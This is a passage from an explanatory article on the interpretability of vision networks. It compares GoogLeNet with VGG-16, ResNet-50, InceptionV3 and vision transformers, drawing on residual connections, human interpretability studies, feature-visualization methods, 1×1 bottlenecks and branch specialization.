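Multiplying only the adjacent weights would account for 1 out of 4.5, or 22% of the effect. In a real network, the contributions don't add up this neatly because there are ReLUs inside the blocks. The number of paths also doubles with every block, so ResNet-50's 16 blocks give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths. Many of these paths are short, which helps explain why deleting one block from a trained ResNet barely changes its accuracy, while deleting a layer from VGG greatly reduces accuracy.

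The formula y = x + f(x) leaves out some details. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) describes two types of block in a small ResNet. In a simple block, the network adds the input to the block's result without first applying ReLU to that result, so the block can contribute negative numbers and erase what the shortcut carries. If a channel arrives at 3 and the block adds −3, the sum is 0. The other type of block halves the grid's height and width and doubles the number of channels, so the network has to convert the input before adding it.

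Shortcuts might also make individual channels harder to understand. All the blocks add to the same running sum, the residual stream, so one block may add a response to fur to a channel that an earlier block used for wheels. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, expected the stream to be "unusually polysemantic" because they treated residual blocks as parallel branches that all add to one shared sum. They suggested paying close attention to the channels inside the blocks, but didn't test their prediction about the stream. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, had earlier suggested that shortcuts might undermine the usual account in which early layers learn local features and later layers learn increasingly global ones.

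For anyone who wants to read a circuit from the weights between adjacent layers, GoogLeNet's lack of residual connections is a good reason to choose it, but the same reason applies equally to AlexNet and VGG-16. Most networks in use today have residual connections, including the language models Olah went on to study, so a method that works only without them won't carry over to those networks.

### Are GoogLeNet's channels easier to understand?

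Olah's team was reporting an impression when it called GoogLeNet's channels unusually meaningful in 2018. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They used the task from the 2020 experiments on GoogLeNet, in which people study reference images for a channel and then choose which of two new photographs activates the channel more.

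| Networks | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 | Width and depth |
| ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B | A modern convolutional design against a vision transformer, which borrows its architecture from language models |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each against a CLIP version | About 1 million training images against 400 million |
| ResNet-50 against Robust ResNet-50 | Training to resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool the network |

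The researchers picked 84 random channels from each network, and 30 people judged each channel. Over 1,900 crowdworkers gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, by far the smallest of the nine, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, did worse. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% across the networks, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret.

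Zimmermann and colleagues found that optimized images helped less than photographs for every network they tested with both. They left out the two transformers because they couldn't find a sound way to make optimized images for them. Robust ResNet-50 did significantly better with optimized images than every other network except GoogLeNet. This result partly supports the claim about clear pictures, but researchers had developed the method for making these images on GoogLeNet.

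The number of optimization steps and the reward for varied images were tuned for GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that these fixed values worked poorly on other networks. The best values could differ even between two channels in the same layer. To make the comparison fairer, they wrote a program that sets the reward separately for each channel. It repeatedly multiplies the reward by ten until the images no longer activate the channel as strongly as the best photograph does, then searches for the largest value at which they still do. They couldn't revisit every design decision in the method, so GoogLeNet may have kept some advantage.

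Photographs need no such tuning, so the scores with photographs are the fairer comparison, and they put GoogLeNet level with most of the other networks. Three details of the study limit even that result:

- For GoogLeNet, the researchers sampled only the final layers of each inception module's branches, as earlier studies had. That left out the narrow 1×1 reductions, which are often polysemantic. For the other convolutional networks, they sampled from convolution and normalization layers more generally, which may have made GoogLeNet look better.
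- They chose the number of channels to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant. The study could easily have missed a gap of 4 points.
- The photographs to choose between came from the extremes of each channel's range. When the researchers used slightly less extreme ones for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with optimized images. They didn't try this on GoogLeNet.

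The study therefore supports the claim that switching to a newer network wouldn't have made single channels easier to understand. It doesn't test the residual argument, because predicting when a channel responds is a different task from working out how earlier channels produce that response.

### Clear pictures from deeper networks

The 2017 method works much less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues write that it fails on a ResNet and a vision transformer no matter how many random transformations the user adds. They averaged the images it produced for a transformer's 1,000 classes and found far more fine, high-frequency detail than in photographs. They hadn't seen this in older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

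Their remedy changes what the optimizer can adjust. Each wave in an image has a strength, r, and a position, φ, known as its phase. Along one line of pixels, a wave is

r · cos(kx + φ)

where x is the pixel's position and k sets how fast the wave alternates. Changing φ slides the wave sideways. The 2017 method lets the optimizer change both r and φ, and only slows the growth of fast waves. Fel and colleagues fix every r at its average over ImageNet photographs, so the optimizer can only slide the waves. If a fast wave typically has a strength of 0.01, it stays at 0.01 however much the network would respond to more of it.

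People recognize objects mainly from the phases, so the optimizer can still produce a shark or a bird when the strengths are fixed. The new method also needs only two random changes at each step, cropping the image and adding noise.

Fel and colleagues compared the methods by making images of ImageNet classes and testing whether six other networks assigned them to the intended class. For images made from a ResNet, the six networks did so 82% to 97% of the time with the new method and 20% to 64% with the old one. For images made from a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% with the new method and 25% to 62% with the old one.

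They also repeated the 2021 occlusion test with 174 people, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Participants who saw the new images predicted the networks' responses significantly better than those who saw images from the 2017 method. The 2017 method's images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images. The transformer was harder to understand than the other two networks, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

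VGG-16 has no shortcuts and ResNet-50 has 16, so their similar results suggest that shortcuts don't make much difference to pictures of classes. The test didn't include channels in the middle of the network, which might behave differently. Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern of fine detail, a method that excludes such patterns will hide that reliance.

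GoogLeNet was not in their main tests, so the results can't rank it against the others, but they suggest that some of its reputation for clear pictures came from a good match between the network and the method. Later studies by Görgün and colleagues in 2025 and Colin and colleagues in 2026 didn't test GoogLeNet either. Scores on the 2026 study's clicking task differed more between networks than scores in Zimmermann and colleagues' study, so the clicking task might be a better test of whether GoogLeNet is unusual.

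### How the alternatives compare

GoogLeNet's main competitors differ as much in how they compute as in how large they are.

| Network | Parameters | Layers with weights | Shortcuts | 1×1 reductions | Evidence on visualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 60 million | 8 | None | No | Recognizable channel images in Yosinski's 2015 toolbox |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 16 | None | No | Level with ResNet-50 in Fel and colleagues' test |
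| GoogLeNet | 7 million | 22 | None | Yes | No network easier in Zimmermann and colleagues' test |
| InceptionV3 | 24 million | 42 | None | Yes | Good DeepDream pictures, but in neither human test |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 50 | 16 | Yes | About 80% with photographs, weak results with the 2017 method |

VGG-16 is the strongest alternative to GoogLeNet for circuit research. It is a plain chain of convolutions with no branches, shortcuts or reductions, so the weights between two layers can be read directly from the file. Mordvintsev published a gallery of its channels in 2016. The only stated reason that clearly favors GoogLeNet over VGG-16 is the quality of its pictures, and neither 2023 study compared people's understanding of the two networks.

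InceptionV3 has replaced GoogLeNet for beginners. The current DeepDream tutorials from TensorFlow and Keras use it, probably because Keras supplies a trained InceptionV3 and no GoogLeNet. InceptionV3 is more accurate and, like GoogLeNet, has no shortcut connections. But a student who starts with it and then reads the Circuits articles has to switch to GoogLeNet, because the channel numbers in those articles don't apply to InceptionV3.

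### The untidy first layer

Most vision networks learn tidy Gabor and color-contrast filters in their first layer. Gabor filters look like small patches of stripes and respond to edges at a particular angle, and color-contrast filters respond where one color meets another. GoogLeNet has both, but Olah's team described them as messy in 2020. The team suspected that the gradient hadn't reached the early layers well during training because GoogLeNet predates batch normalization, but said they had no way of knowing.

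The TF-Slim copy, which uses batch normalization, has cleaner filters in its first layer. That fits the team's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the copies were trained separately and differ in other ways. In 2021, *Branch Specialization* used the TF-Slim copy to analyze the weights between the first two layers.

Training without batch normalization may also make a network depend more on chance. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained a version of VGG-16 on small photographs, using four random starts with batch normalization and four without. Accuracy averaged 86.0% with it and 79.4% without, and varied about three times as much between the runs without it. They didn't look at first-layer filters, and their images were much smaller than GoogLeNet's. Still, someone who finds an odd filter in GoogLeNet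 should check a separately trained copy before treating the filter as typical of vision networks.

### Bottlenecks and branches

GoogLeNet's 1×1 reductions save computation, but they sit between the channels that researchers want to connect. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) report that these narrow layers are often polysemantic because they compress so much information. They usually skip these layers by multiplying together the weights on either side, as Olah and colleagues did for the car detector, and call the results "expanded weights".

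Multiplying ignores the ReLU in between, which can hide a connection completely. The clearest example in *Visualizing Weights* comes from expanding across a whole module. Channel 345 of 3b detects the boundaries of objects, partly from changes between fine detail and smooth areas. It responds whichever side has the detail. In simplified form, let h be the amount of fine detail on the left and k the amount on the right. Two channels in 3a compute

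A = ReLU(h − k)

B = ReLU(k − h)

and the boundary detector adds them. With h = 3 and k = 1, A is 2, B is 0 and the boundary detector gets 2. Without the ReLUs, the sum is

(h − k) + (k − h) = 0

for every possible image. The expanded weights would suggest that fine detail has no effect on the boundary detector, when it is one of the main things the detector uses. One remedy is to compute the gradient for a particular photograph, which shows the connection that is active in that case.

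The narrow 1×1 layers are a reason to choose AlexNet or VGG-16 over GoogLeNet, but not to choose newer networks such as ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, which have them too. *Weight Banding* describes horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layers of GoogLeNet and other common networks, including VGG19, so the stripes don't favor the VGG networks. These networks all have a pooling step before their fully connected layers. Weights near the end of such a network may reflect its design more than the objects it recognizes.

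GoogLeNet's branches also have an advantage that nobody seems to have mentioned when choosing it. Similar channels tend to gather in the same branch. *Branch Specialization* reports that all nine of the channels in 3a that compare color with black and white are in the 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the module's 256 channels. If each had landed in a branch at random, the probability would have been about

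(32/256)⁹ = (1/8)⁹ ≈ 1 in 134 million

In 3b, all 30 curve-related channels are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the 480 channels. A larger filter may suit curves better, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 5×5 branch of 3a specializes in color and has no curve-related channels. A researcher who finds one interesting channel in GoogLeNet therefore knows where to look for related ones. In a plain network like VGG-16, related channels can be anywhere in a layer.

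### How to choose a shared network

A group that wants to build on common results should first agree on a single weights file, with a checksum, and make sure it stays available. The network's name isn't enough to identify the weights, because different copies of GoogLeNet have different weights.

The group can then estimate the cost of covering the whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing ResNet-50's 26,560 filters would cost about $95,000. If full coverage is too expensive, the group should sample channels at random instead of choosing the ones with the best pictures.

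When choosing a network, earlier findings matter more than a small advantage in clarity. To test a new method for finding features, researchers need a network in which they already know some of the features, and GoogLeNet has more known features than the other networks in the table. But if someone tuned the method's settings on GoogLeNet, a good result there is weak evidence that the method works in general.

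The remaining considerations depend on the question:

| Purpose | Reasonable choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a published GoogLeNet circuit | The copy used in the original work | Other copies have different channels |
| Testing a new way to find features | GoogLeNet | Known curve, color and animal detectors to compare with |
| Reading circuits directly from weights | VGG-16 | No shortcuts, branches or reductions |
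| Studying first-layer filters | The TF-Slim copy, plus another network | Cleaner filters than the original |
| Comparing visualization methods | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer | The 2017 method works well on only some networks |
| Making claims about current vision systems | A recent transformer | GoogLeNet lacks the residual stream and attention layers |

A second network is most useful when it differs from GoogLeNet in the property that might explain the result. If a circuit in GoogLeNet might depend on the network's branches, VGG-16 is a good check because it has none. If the circuit might depend on the dogs in ImageNet, a GoogLeNet trained on photographs of places is a better check because only the training data change.
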